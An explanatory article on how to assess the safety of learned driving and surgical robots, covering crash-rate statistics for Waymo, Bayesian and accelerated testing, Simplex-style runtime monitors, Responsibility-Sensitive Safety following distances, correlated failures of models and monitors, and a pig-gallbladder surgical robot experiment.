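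IIHS also criticises the federal reporting system. Companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate their crash rates. The IIHS researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate reports and judge which crashes a person would have reported. Quartz (2026) cites analysts who add that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

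Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately. At the national rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to cause 2.8 deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, that mileage would only support an upper limit of 1.10 per 100 million, slightly worse than the human rate. None, some or all of Waymo's three serious crashes could have been fatal, so its death rate could be anywhere from far below the human rate to roughly equal to it. The national rate is also an imperfect comparison, because it includes freeways and counts people killed, whereas Waymo counts its vehicles in crashes.

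Small subsets raise the same problem. Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had caused no serious crashes in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2. Human drivers who average 1.2 would also have none about 30% of the time, so having none is weak evidence unless the expected number is at least three.

### A thousand gallbladders

In the best-known experiment with a learned surgical system, the robot clipped and cut correctly on all eight of the pig gallbladders it attempted. Eight clean trials leave a failure rate of up to

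1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 31%

at 95% confidence. Thirty out of thirty would leave up to 9.5%. A clean series of 30 is a good result for a laboratory, but a surgeon who injured the bile duct in one patient in eleven would not keep operating.

| Limit to show | Clean operations needed |
|---|---|
| 0.72% (robot-assisted, older US patients) | 415 |
| 0.3% (emergency keyhole surgery) | about 1,000 |
| 0.23% (keyhole, older US patients) | about 1,300 |
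| 0.1% (planned keyhole surgery) | about 3,000 |

Counting steps instead of operations does not help. Eight operations of 17 steps each give 136 steps without a failure, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 2.2% per step. That compounds to 31% over a 17-step operation, the same figure as counting whole operations gives. The calculation also assumes that all steps are equally risky and fail independently.

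Good robots would often fail this test too. A robot with a true injury rate of 0.1%, a third of the 0.3% limit, has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 operations without an injury. To give it an 80% chance of passing, an authority would have to plan for about 3,050 operations and accept up to four injuries. A hospital would also have to follow up each patient before counting an operation as injury-free, because some duct injuries are discovered only after the patient has gone home.

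### Evidence from somewhere else

A thousand operations on people is a great deal to ask of a system that may be unsafe, so developers look for trials that put nobody at risk. A simulator can run 10,000 gallbladder removals in a short time, and 10,000 clean runs would show that the simulated injury rate is below 0.03%. The rate in patients is what matters, and the connection between them is a ratio r:

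real rate ≤ r × simulated rate.

The 10,000 runs support a limit of 0.3% if the developer can show that r is at most 10, but they support no limit if r is unknown. The same applies to bench tests on pig tissue, because the tissue does not bleed or move with breathing and is rarely inflamed in the way that hides a duct.

Measuring r directly would require counting duct injuries in both settings, which the simulator was supposed to make unnecessary. A developer can instead check whether the simulator predicts the frequency of events that are common enough to count, such as dropped clips or failed grasps. Extending the result to duct injuries then requires arguing that the same mechanisms cause both, which is plausible for injuries caused by a slip of the instrument but less so for those caused by confusing one duct with another.

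Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are good evidence about how the software handles the kinds of fatal crashes that people cause. They can't reveal fatal mistakes that only a machine would make, because every case came from a human crash.

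Supervised use takes place in real conditions, but the supervisor prevents some of the failures that the developer wants to count. Each time a safety driver or surgeon takes over, someone has to work out what would have happened otherwise. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the same difficulty with a monitor that brakes, because a safe outcome afterwards does not prove that braking was necessary. Engineers can simulate the missing outcome from the recorded data, but the result depends on how they model the other road users. A falling number of takeovers is not enough to show that the car has improved, because its supervisors may have come to trust it too much.

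### Rates too low to test

More testing is not a practical way to verify the strictest targets. Demonstrating a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one machine running continuously. Waymo's total driverless mileage equals about nine million hours, assuming an average speed of 30 miles an hour. If no failures had occurred in that time, the record would support a limit of 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about 330 times looser than the target that Levy and Perl borrowed from aviation for their emergency brake.

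Two papers of 1993, one by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini and the other by Ricky Butler and George Finelli, made this point about software for aircraft and other critical systems. Such targets are sometimes called ultra-high reliability. A simple calculation shows why a long clean record gives so little comfort. If an assessor begins with no reason to prefer one failure rate to another, and the system then runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

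∫ e^(−2λt) dλ / ∫ e^(−λt) dλ = 1/2,

with λ, the failure rate, running from zero upwards. A thousand clean hours therefore justify only even odds on the next thousand. Anyone who wants high confidence over a long future has to bring evidence from outside the test.

### Combining a prior belief with the record

Engineers usually have evidence besides the test record. For example, they may have proved properties of a simple braking monitor, or know how often similar designs turned out to be sound. Bayesian inference combines a prior belief based on this evidence with the test record, but it normally requires a probability distribution over all possible failure rates, which nobody can justify in detail. When there are few or no failures, the invented details can determine the result.

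Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, have the assessor state only a confidence θ that the car already meets an engineering goal ε. The method then considers every distribution consistent with that statement and uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the final claim. For n clean miles and a claimed limit p, this worst case puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest only just above p. Bayes' theorem then gives

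confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Take p as the human death rate in the RAND study and ε as a rate 100 times lower. The miles needed for 95% confidence depend heavily on θ:

| Confidence beforehand that the goal is met | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs almost exactly as many miles as Kalra and Paddock calculated. One who starts with 95% needs none, because they have already accepted the claim. The method rigorously derives what follows from this starting confidence, θ, but cannot supply it. The hard question is then whether it is reasonable to be 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. For a foundation model alone, it surely isn't. It could be reasonable for a model checked by a simple monitor that engineers have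 verified, if the monitor catches nearly everything dangerous.

Under Zhao and colleagues' theorem, one death raises the requirement for an assessor who started with 90% confidence from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. In the worst-case distribution, a car that meets the goal almost never kills anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the car has missed it. The classical method requires only 435 million miles after one death. Even without a death, no amount of driving can support a limit stricter than ε, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates.

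The formula treats each mile as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop this assumption and find that an assessor needs a minimum level of confidence in the system before testing begins. If the assessor starts with less, favourable results eventually reduce that confidence. When failures come in clusters, a long run without failures may only mean that the test never reached the conditions in which the system fails.

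Records that lack detail can also mislead. A monitor that checks a car's path can fail by braking for no reason or by allowing a dangerous path, and a log that counts only "failures" does not distinguish the two. Salako and Muhammad show that even analyses meant to be cautious can draw dangerously optimistic conclusions from such data.

### Concentrating on rare scenarios

Most miles are uneventful and teach an assessor almost nothing about rare crashes. Accelerated testing therefore generates dangerous scenarios far more often than they occur on the road, and corrects for this afterwards. Under importance sampling, the standard method, each simulated crash counts with a weight:

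estimated rate = (1/n) Σ w(x_i) × crash(x_i), where w(x) = P(x) / Q(x).

P(x) is how often scenario x occurs in real traffic, Q(x) is how often the test generates it, and crash(x) is 1 if the car crashes and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a van hides an oncoming motorcycle in one unprotected turn in 100,000. The car would have to make 300 million turns in ordinary driving without hitting a hidden motorcycle to show that such collisions happen in fewer than one turn in 100 million. In a simulator where every turn has a hidden motorcycle, 3,000 turns without a collision show that the car hits fewer than one in 1,000 of them. Multiplying that rate by the 1-in-100,000 chance of meeting a hidden motorcycle gives the same limit of one in 100 million, with 100,000 times fewer turns.

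The saving comes entirely from P(x), which the simulator did not measure. If vans actually hide motorcycles in one turn in 10,000, the true limit is ten times looser. The simulated rider also has to behave like a real one. A rider who follows a recorded track and never brakes makes the turn look more dangerous than it is, while one who always gives way makes it look safer. Salako and Muhammad list validated simulation models among the typical requirements of these methods.

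The list of scenarios is also a weakness. The weights can't correct for a danger that nobody included, so accelerated testing is best at measuring dangers that engineers already understand. Only real driving can bound how often unlisted dangers occur, and the rule of three applies again. Ten million miles without one would still allow up to 30 per 100 million miles, about 30 times the human death rate. If one in 30 were fatal, that alone could double the risk of death.

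### When the model changes

All these calculations assume a fixed system, but Waymo retrains its models and pools miles from every software release on its safety page. Pooling is reasonable for judging whether the service as a whole has reduced crashes. It does not establish that the version now on the road is as safe as the average of its predecessors. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict position that tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested.

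Zhao and colleagues work out an intermediate position. Version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor, as before, was 90% confident that it met the goal. Version B replaces it. How far A's miles count depends on φ, the assessor's confidence that B is no worse than A:

| Confidence that B is no worse | Further clean miles B needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
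| 80% | about 170 million |

When φ is 80%, B needs more miles than A did, because A started with the assessor's 90% confidence in its design, whereas B has only a weaker claim to be no worse than A. If φ is below 100%, a very long clean record for A can even increase the number of miles B needs. Such a record is evidence that A was extraordinarily safe, so B could be much worse than A.

Old miles may count to the extent that a developer can justify a high φ. Replaying A's recorded drives, especially its near misses, through B would help if the replay predicts behaviour on the road. The case is stronger if the safety claim rests mainly on a monitor that the update did not change. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such a monitor could keep the car's overall failure rate roughly constant while the learned parts change. Even then, a retrained model may produce kinds of bad path that the monitor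 has never had to catch.

An update can fail to fix the problem it was written for. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses with flashing red lights. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy, and that NHTSA has opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026. A citywide injury rate doesn't show these violations, so regression tests have to cover specific rules as well as totals.

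A large fleet can also collect new evidence quickly. Waymo drives more than four million miles a week. Human drivers would have about 3.4 serious crashes over four weeks of that mileage, so four weeks without one is enough to show that a new version causes fewer serious crashes than people do. The equivalent test for deaths takes well over a year. If a new version had twice as many injury crashes as its predecessor, about 21 a month instead of 11, Waymo would probably notice within the month. But a doubling of serious crashes, from roughly two a year to five, could be mistaken for chance even after twelve months.

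Releasing new versions gradually limits the harm while evidence accumulates. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues on "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer starts with little exposure and expands as failure-free operation raises the conservative estimate of safety for the next period. Surgery has much less volume than driving. If ten hospitals each performed five operations a week with the robot, 1,000 operations would take 20 weeks. A developer that retrained every month would never complete 1,000 operations on one version, so it would have to freeze the model or show that each new version was no worse.

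## Verified limits and fallbacks around a driving model

A foundation model is far too large for a verifier to check, but engineers can verify a small program that tests each path before the car follows it. Such a monitor could justify some of the prior confidence that conservative Bayesian inference requires.

### How a Simplex design works

The usual way to put verified limits and fallbacks around a driving model is the Simplex architecture, which pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple verified one. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

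In a car with a learned planner, the model proposes a path. A runtime monitor predicts where the car would be after following that path for one cycle, perhaps a tenth of a second, and checks whether the fallback controller could still keep the car safe from there. If so, the car follows the path; otherwise, the fallback controls the steering and brakes until the monitor accepts a new proposal.

*Certified Control* (2021) defines a safe region, which contains the states in which the car is within its operating limits and has not collided with anything. Inside it is a smaller recovery region, from which the fallback can always keep the car in the safe region. The monitor has to act at the edge of the recovery region, because a car can be past saving before it hits anything. For example, no fallback can prevent a collision when a car travelling at motorway speed is one metre behind a stationary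 lorry.

Suppose the model proposes an unprotected turn that takes four seconds, and an oncoming car is 80 metres away, travelling at 15 m/s. At a steady speed, the oncoming car covers 60 metres in four seconds, so the turn looks safe. If its driver accelerates at 3 m/s², it covers 84 metres. A monitor that allows for this acceleration rejects the turn, and the fallback keeps the autonomous vehicle at the line, whereas a monitor that allows for only 2 m/s² calculates 76 metres and accepts the turn.

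The safety proof works by induction. The car starts in the recovery region, every accepted path leaves it there, and if the monitor rejects a path, the fallback keeps the car safe. Engineers therefore have to prove that the monitor accepts only such paths, that the fallback works from anywhere in the recovery region, and that the switch to the fallback can't be bypassed. They don't have to prove anything about the model, because the proof would hold even if the model output random paths, although the car would then rarely reach its destination.

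Like closed-loop verification, the proof assumes that the measured positions and speeds are right, that the brakes perform as specified, and that other road users stay within stated limits.

Engineers disagree about how much of this they must verify in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that focuses most of the verification on the fallback, monitor and decision logic, and another that assumes nothing about the fallback. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) takes the second approach, using checks during operation instead of proving the fallback safe in advance. For a car, this could mean checking a complete stopping manoeuvre before allowing each new step. If the next proposal failed the check, the car would carry out the last manoeuvre that had passed. The fallback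 could then be a neural network too, but the checker would still need verification.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that existing filters focus on collisions, road boundaries and whether the next manoeuvre is feasible, and don't check whether the car can still complete its trip. A car that stays stopped at a junction would therefore pass most of them.

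### A following distance with a proof

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is the best-known set of rules for such a monitor. Its inventors work at Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving technology. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, rule out absolute safety because a car surrounded by traffic can't stop other cars from swerving into it. They aim instead for a car that never causes a crash and can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

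One of their rules is not to hit someone from behind. The worst case they consider is that the front car brakes hard while the rear car is still accelerating, and the rear car starts to brake only after its response time. The minimum gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time, b_r is the least braking it will then apply, and b_f is the most the front car will apply.

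Let both cars travel at 25 metres per second (56 miles an hour), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_r = 4 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s². During the response time the rear car covers 12.9 metres and reaches 26.5 metres per second. It needs another 87.8 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 39.1:

12.9 + 87.8 − 39.1 ≈ 62 metres.

Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* explains that if the gap falls below this minimum, the car must brake until it has restored the gap or stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always follows this rule never hits the car in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_f.

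Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, used a theorem prover to check this kind of argument for cars following or approaching each other along a lane. Their proof covers every controller that stays within the rules, so it doesn't depend on how a model chooses the car's speed. They also derived monitors that compare measured motion with the motion assumed in the proof. These can detect when the proof no longer applies, for instance because a car is braking harder than the assumed maximum.

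### Who chooses the numbers

The formula gives very different distances under different assumptions. In the table, both cars travel at 25 metres per second and only the stated value changes.

| Assumption | Minimum gap | Gap in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Values in the example | 62 m | 2.5 |
| Response time of 1 s | 85 m | 3.4 |
| Own braking at least 6 m/s² | 32 m | 1.3 |
| Own braking at least 2 m/s² | 149 m | 6.0 |
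| Front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 69 m | 2.8 |
| Front car can stop instantly | 101 m | 4.0 |

Even 62 metres is longer than the two-second gap that many drivers learn. If every car kept a 62-metre gap, a lane could carry about 1,350 five-metre cars an hour, compared with about 1,000 at 85 metres. Other drivers are also more likely to move into long gaps. A car that merges into the middle of a 62-metre gap leaves about 28 metres behind it, so the automated car has to brake, and the next driver may do the same.

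Shorter gaps rest on riskier assumptions. If the automated car keeps a gap of exactly 62 metres and the car in front brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, then in the worst case the automated car hits it at about 8 metres per second (18 miles an hour), even though its software has followed every rule. The automated car might avoid this crash by braking harder than the required 4 m/s², but the proof no longer guarantees that it will.

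Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, because they determine what one driver may assume about another. Setting them is another decision about how much risk to tolerate. Data on how often cars brake harder than 8 m/s² can inform that decision but cannot settle it.

### When the monitor and the model fail together

Suppose the model makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one error in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous path gets through at a rate of

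10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ per hour,

or once in a million hours. Now suppose that a share c of the model's errors has a cause that also defeats the monitor:

joint rate = 10⁻³ × [c + (1 − c) × 10⁻³].

| Errors that defeat both | Joint rate per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,000,000 hours |
| 0.1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 500,000 hours |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 91,000 hours |
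| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 9,900 hours |

If the monitor also misses 10% of the driving model's errors, their combined failure rate is about 100 times higher than a calculation that assumes independent failures would suggest. Improving the monitor on the other 90% of errors would barely help, because the shared failures account for nearly all of the combined rate.

Testing also cannot easily show that c is small. To establish at 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than one error in 1,000, whatever the cause, a developer needs about 3,000 real errors with none missed. At one error per 1,000 hours, this takes three million hours of driving, the same as testing the whole car against a limit of 10⁻⁶. Simulated errors are quicker to collect, but they come from causes engineers already know. Most of the case for independence therefore has to come from the design.

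Shared cameras are the most obvious threat to the monitor's independence from the driving model, because low sun can blind both at once. A shared map can give both the wrong position for a lane that roadworks have moved. Training data are a subtler problem, since two separately built networks may both fail to recognise a person crouching beside a wheel if both were trained on too few examples.

If neither component detects a pedestrian, she isn't on the list of objects that the monitor checks. The monitor then approves the path, and the car may hit her at full speed without breaking any proven rule. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Shortly afterwards, Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, wrote in *When it comes to AV safety experience counts* that the police video was a sign of how hard it still was to detect and classify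 objects.

A monitor can depend less on recognition if it treats any solid lidar return in the car's path as an obstacle, whatever the object is. Zheng and colleagues propose that perception components also report when their output is uncertain or an observation is missing. The monitor could then treat an unobserved area as occupied. Both measures help when glare hides a pedestrian, but they cause more braking for steam, spray and plastic bags.

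Some missed detections do no harm, and *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that a safety model is needed to decide which ones matter. Missing a parked car on the far side of the road may change nothing, but a system that misses one in the lane ahead can't apply the RSS distance to it.

### What the developers have built

Mobileye counts perception failures separately from failures of driving policy, which RSS governs. For perception, its *True Redundancy* describes two channels, one using cameras and the other radar and lidar, each of which has to build a full picture of the road on its own. More commonly, developers merge data from all the sensors into one picture, so an error in the merging can affect the whole system.

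Combining sensors is attractive partly because it can reduce the recorded driving needed to support a safety target. In the 2017 paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that their method can support a fatality target of 10⁻⁹ per hour with about 10⁵ hours of recorded driving. If a channel has no failures in that time, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Multiplying the bounds for two channels gives about 10⁻⁹, provided the channels fail independently and each hour counts as one trial. But if just 1% of one channel's failures also affect the other, the joint rate could be as high as 3 × 10⁻⁷, about 300 times the target. Cameras and radar work on different physical principles, which makes shared sensor failures less likely, but heavy snow can degrade both.

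Combining the channels safely is difficult. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* reports Shashua's 2025 explanation that if any one of three sensors can trigger the brakes, needless braking becomes about three times as likely. A majority vote avoids this for a yes-or-no decision, but three systems that propose three different paths may have no majority. Mobileye's answer is Primary-Guardian-Fallback, which resembles Simplex. A guardian judges the primary system's output and a fallback is ready to replace it, so a failure has to involve at least two subsystems.

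Waymo's validation layer is separate from its driving model but depends partly on that model's output. According to Waymo's 2025 account, the decoder of its foundation model generates both the car's paths and "signals for trajectory validation". An error in the shared representation could therefore corrupt both a path and the information used to check it. Waymo says the layer uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, and calls it a "hard backstop". It hasn't published a proof that the layer works as one, or said how much of the checking would still work if the decoder's signals were wrong.

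Waymo also uses the foundation model outside the car, in the simulator that tests the driving software and the "Critic" that evaluates it. Waymo says a good critic prevents the driving software from "grading its own homework", but a critic built on the same model may make the same errors. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that even the best AI models hallucinate. He was warning about single end-to-end systems, but the warning also applies to a learned checker.

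Waymo's crash record is better evidence for its design than these descriptions are, because it includes every failure shared by the model and the monitor that has led to a reported crash. But it can't give the rate of shared failures too rare to have appeared yet.

In a car built on NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super, a monitor could compare the model's coarse decisions with its proposed path and reject a path that crosses a junction when the decision was to yield. This would catch contradictions, but the model produces both outputs, so both could contain the same mistake about an oncoming car.

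### Letting the model set the limits

Fixed limits work badly when the weather changes, because a following distance long enough for snow is needlessly long on dry asphalt, and a shorter one can be deadly on snow. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets a vision-language model adjust the limits. Every two seconds, the model labels the road surface, weather, time of day and lighting in the front camera's image. A table converts the surface label into a friction value μ of 0.8 for dry roads, 0.4 for wet roads or 0.2 for snow. The other labels determine a visibility score.

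The friction value limits the braking and steering available together:

√(a_x² + a_y²) ≤ μg,

where a_x is acceleration or braking along the road, a_y is the sideways acceleration in a bend and g is gravity. It also limits the car's own braking in the RSS formula, and poor visibility adds extra following distance. A conventional controller then chooses the steering and speed within these limits 20 times a second, without waiting for the slower model.

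Yang and colleagues tested the system in the CARLA driving simulator. In the hardest test, the car ahead braked sharply to a stop. A run succeeded if the car under test stayed in its lane and stopped at a safe distance. They ran each controller 18 times per condition.

| Controller | Dry, clear day | Wet, rainy night | Snow, clear night | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety limits | 100% | 50% | 6% | 52% |
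| Model adjusts driving style only | 100% | 78% | 50% | 76% |
| Fixed limits for good conditions | 100% | 94% | 50% | 82% |
| VLM-CASE | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 54 successes are encouraging, but even if the trials had been independent, they would only rule out a failure rate above 5.4% at 95% confidence. The evidence is weaker than that because the trials were 18 scenarios, each repeated three times.

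The larger problem is that the unverified model now sets the limits meant to contain it. If it labels a snowy road as dry, the controller uses a friction value of 0.8, the same value the fixed-limit controller used when it failed half of its snow runs. The proof then guarantees safety only on a road with four times the actual grip. After fine-tuning, the model labelled the road surface correctly in 99.4% of test images, which came from the same simulator as its training images. At that accuracy and one label every two seconds, it would mislabel the surface about ten times an hour, though some errors would be harmless, such as calling a dry road wet.

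One remedy would be to let the model tighten the limits but never loosen them. The default limits would then have to assume snow, so the car would drive slowly even on dry summer roads. An independent source, such as a temperature sensor or measurements of wheel slip, might provide a better check, although Yang and colleagues note that wheel slip indicates the surface condition only once the car is on that surface.

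### More than one gate

A collision monitor can't detect every dangerous decision. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot handing someone a knife. A physical filter can keep the arm from colliding with anything and still allow it to offer the blade first. Similarly, a car passing a stopped school bus may keep a safe distance from every visible object until a child steps out.

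Kim and colleagues, including a researcher at NVIDIA, therefore propose two gates. A decision gate checks the plan and can reject it or ask the user for clarification. An action gate checks each movement against physical limits just before the machine carries it out. They separate the gates because judging a plan may need a large, slow model, while preventing a collision needs a fast, simple calculation. They think safety training the foundation model isn't enough, because nothing would stop a wrong output from reaching the motors.

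They also set a demanding standard of independence, under which the guardrail should share no parameters or training objectives with the model it checks, and as little training data as possible. They concede that this may be hard to achieve when the guardrail is itself a foundation model, because models from different companies learn from overlapping data, and they call for ways to measure the shared risk.

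The paper argues for an architecture and reports no experiments. It makes a good case that one kind of check will miss some dangers, but it doesn't establish how many a second gate would catch. The action gate is the easier of the two gates to certify, because a program can check a rule like "keep 62 metres back" but not one like "do nothing inappropriate near a school".

### When stopping is the dangerous choice

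Each extra gate adds a condition that can stop the system. Kim and colleagues describe a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A strict rule about hot objects near children would stop the robot while it still held the pan. They would rather the robot widened its clearance from 0.3 metres to 1 metre, slowed down and put the pan somewhere farther away.

Cars face the same problem, because a stationary car is safe only in some places. A car that cuts its engine and steering in the middle lane of a motorway, for example, hasn't reached a safe state. Steiner's *Safety Architectures for Self-Driving Cars* says that self-driving cars must be "fail-operational", meaning they keep working after a fault. Automotive IQ's *The first level-3 automated vehicle is on the road* similarly says that the safe state has to preserve some power and function.

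Hard braking can also cause a rear-end crash. Suppose a monitor detects a pedestrian who isn't there and brakes the car at 8 m/s² from 25 m/s. A human driver follows 1.5 seconds behind, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s². The human's car hits the automated one at 12.5 m/s (28 mph). If the automated car had braked at 4 m/s², the driver behind would have stopped with 26 metres to spare. Gentle braking is therefore the better response to a doubtful alarm, but if the pedestrian is real, the car could fail to stop in time and kill them.

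On a slippery bend, braking can use up grip that the car needs for steering. With a friction coefficient μ of 0.2, the tyres can provide just under 2 m/s² of acceleration for braking and cornering combined. Taking a bend with a 100-metre radius at 14 m/s uses all of it, leaving none for braking. In the VLM-CASE tests, the fixed-limit controller often left its lane on snow because it tried to brake and steer harder than the surface allowed. Slowing down before the bend avoids this, so the monitor has to intervene much earlier than a check for imminent collisions would.

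In an unprotected turn, the safe response changes within seconds. Before the car enters the oncoming lane, the fallback should wait at the line. Once the car is in that lane, stopping leaves it in the path of oncoming traffic, so completing the turn is usually safer. A monitor that can only approve a path or brake has no good option then. The monitor needs to check before entry that the car can complete the turn, and the fallback must be able to finish it if the model fails halfway through.

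TTTech Auto's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* describes a design by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz with four separate subsystems: a primary driver, a fallback driver, a monitor and a decision system that chooses between the two drivers' outputs. After a failure, the car can keep driving to a safe place such as an emergency lane.

Reaching that lane makes the fallback harder to verify. Braking in a straight line takes a few equations and a speed measurement. Pulling over requires the fallback to find the lane and check for vehicles approaching from behind and people standing on the hard shoulder. It needs much of the perception that the main system uses to do this, so a failure that disabled the model could disable the fallback too. Developers can give the fallback its own sensors and computer, or restrict the operational design domain to slower roads with frequent places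 to stop. The first option adds cost and another perception system to test, and the second limits where the car can go.

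## Verified limits and surgeon takeover around a surgical model

Engineers can put verified limits around a surgical model too, but soft tissue gives them few fixed points to measure from, and the fallback is usually a surgeon. How often the limits or the surgeon must intervene depends on how the model behaves on its own. The best-known evidence comes from the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer, a system that Johns Hopkins University researchers developed with Stanford and the company Optosurgical. *SRT-H* (2025) reports that the system clipped and cut the duct and artery on eight gallbladders from dead pigs without human correction.

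### The gallbladder experiment

The system consists of a planner that chooses the next step in words and a low-level policy that turns those words into movement. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the planner takes in the five latest endoscope frames every three seconds and outputs the next task, such as placing the second clip on the left tube; a flag for whether the robot needs to correct itself; and a correction chosen from 18 possible movements, such as moving the right arm to the right. If the flag is on, the low-level policy receives the correction; otherwise, it receives the task. It combines that instruction with images from the endoscope and two cameras on the instruments to generate about two seconds of motion.

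The researchers divided the work into 17 tasks. The robot first grasps the neck of the gallbladder. It then places three clips on each tube and cuts between them. It returns to a home position after every clip and cut, so each tube takes eight tasks. People load the clips and swap the clip applier for scissors while the robot pauses.

*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) published the training data, which contains more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig organs and lasts about 20 hours, though *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* gives roughly 16,000 demonstrations and 17 hours. Two research assistants without clinical training drove the robot after a surgical resident taught them the procedure. They recorded both normal executions and recoveries, in which they deliberately put an instrument in a bad position and then corrected it.

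To reuse each organ, the researchers practised with clips that did not latch and stopped the scissors before the blades closed. Only the last demonstration of each clip or cut was real. For the other cuts, they later edited the recorded motion so that the blades closed. Most of the demonstrations of cutting, the one irreversible step, therefore stopped just before the cut.

The robot completed all 17 tasks on all eight organs and recovered from its own mistakes without help. In one video, the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once before the planner redirects it to one. In a preliminary comparison, the robot moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon and moved less overall, but took about 41% longer.

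In tests, the planner chose the right task 97% of the time, set the correction flag properly 95% of the time and picked the right correction 70% of the time. About five of the 100 flag settings in a five-minute operation would therefore be wrong. Many of those errors are harmless, because the planner can raise a missed flag three seconds later. That delay is short enough for a failed grasp, but scissors can close in less than three seconds.

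Self-correction also falls short of an independent monitor, because the planner and the low-level policy learned from the same demonstrations and rely on the same endoscope. A misleading view can therefore affect both. Eight successes out of eight, as calculated earlier, are consistent with a failure rate of up to 31%.

### What the bench left out

Bench tissue neither bleeds nor moves with breathing. In this experiment, a third robot arm also held it almost vertical and still, a rack supported it from below, and a clamp on the cystic duct kept bile from leaking into view. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* reports that the robot coped with changed starting positions and with blood-like dye on the tissue. The dye tests whether the model tolerates an unfamiliar colour, but a bleeding artery also keeps obscuring the view with fresh blood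 and makes stopping the bleeding more urgent than clipping.

Hansen and colleagues also did the hardest part of the job before recording, by dissecting each organ until both tubes were clearly visible. They excluded about 10% of organs for abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct or branched. The task labels refer to the "left tube" and "right tube", which are only "typically" the cystic duct and the cystic artery. The experiment therefore tested whether a robot could clip and cut a tube that people had already exposed and assigned to it. It could not show whether a model can tell the cystic duct from the common bile duct in an inflamed abdomen.

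The exclusions would define the certificate's operational design domain. Somebody would have to recognise each patient with abnormal anatomy before handing over control, and screening mistakes would count towards the system's failure rate.

### From dead organs to live animals

Nelson, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Open-H-Embodiment*, have since assembled a much larger surgical dataset, with 780 hours of video and instrument motion from more than 50 institutions. They used it to train GR00T-H, a vision-language-action model for medical robots. GR00T-H completed a suturing benchmark from start to finish in 25% of trials, and none of the other models they evaluated completed it in any trial. On a 29-step suturing sequence on animal tissue, it averaged 64% success. If that is the success rate of each step and the steps fail independently, the chance of completing all 29 is about two in a million.

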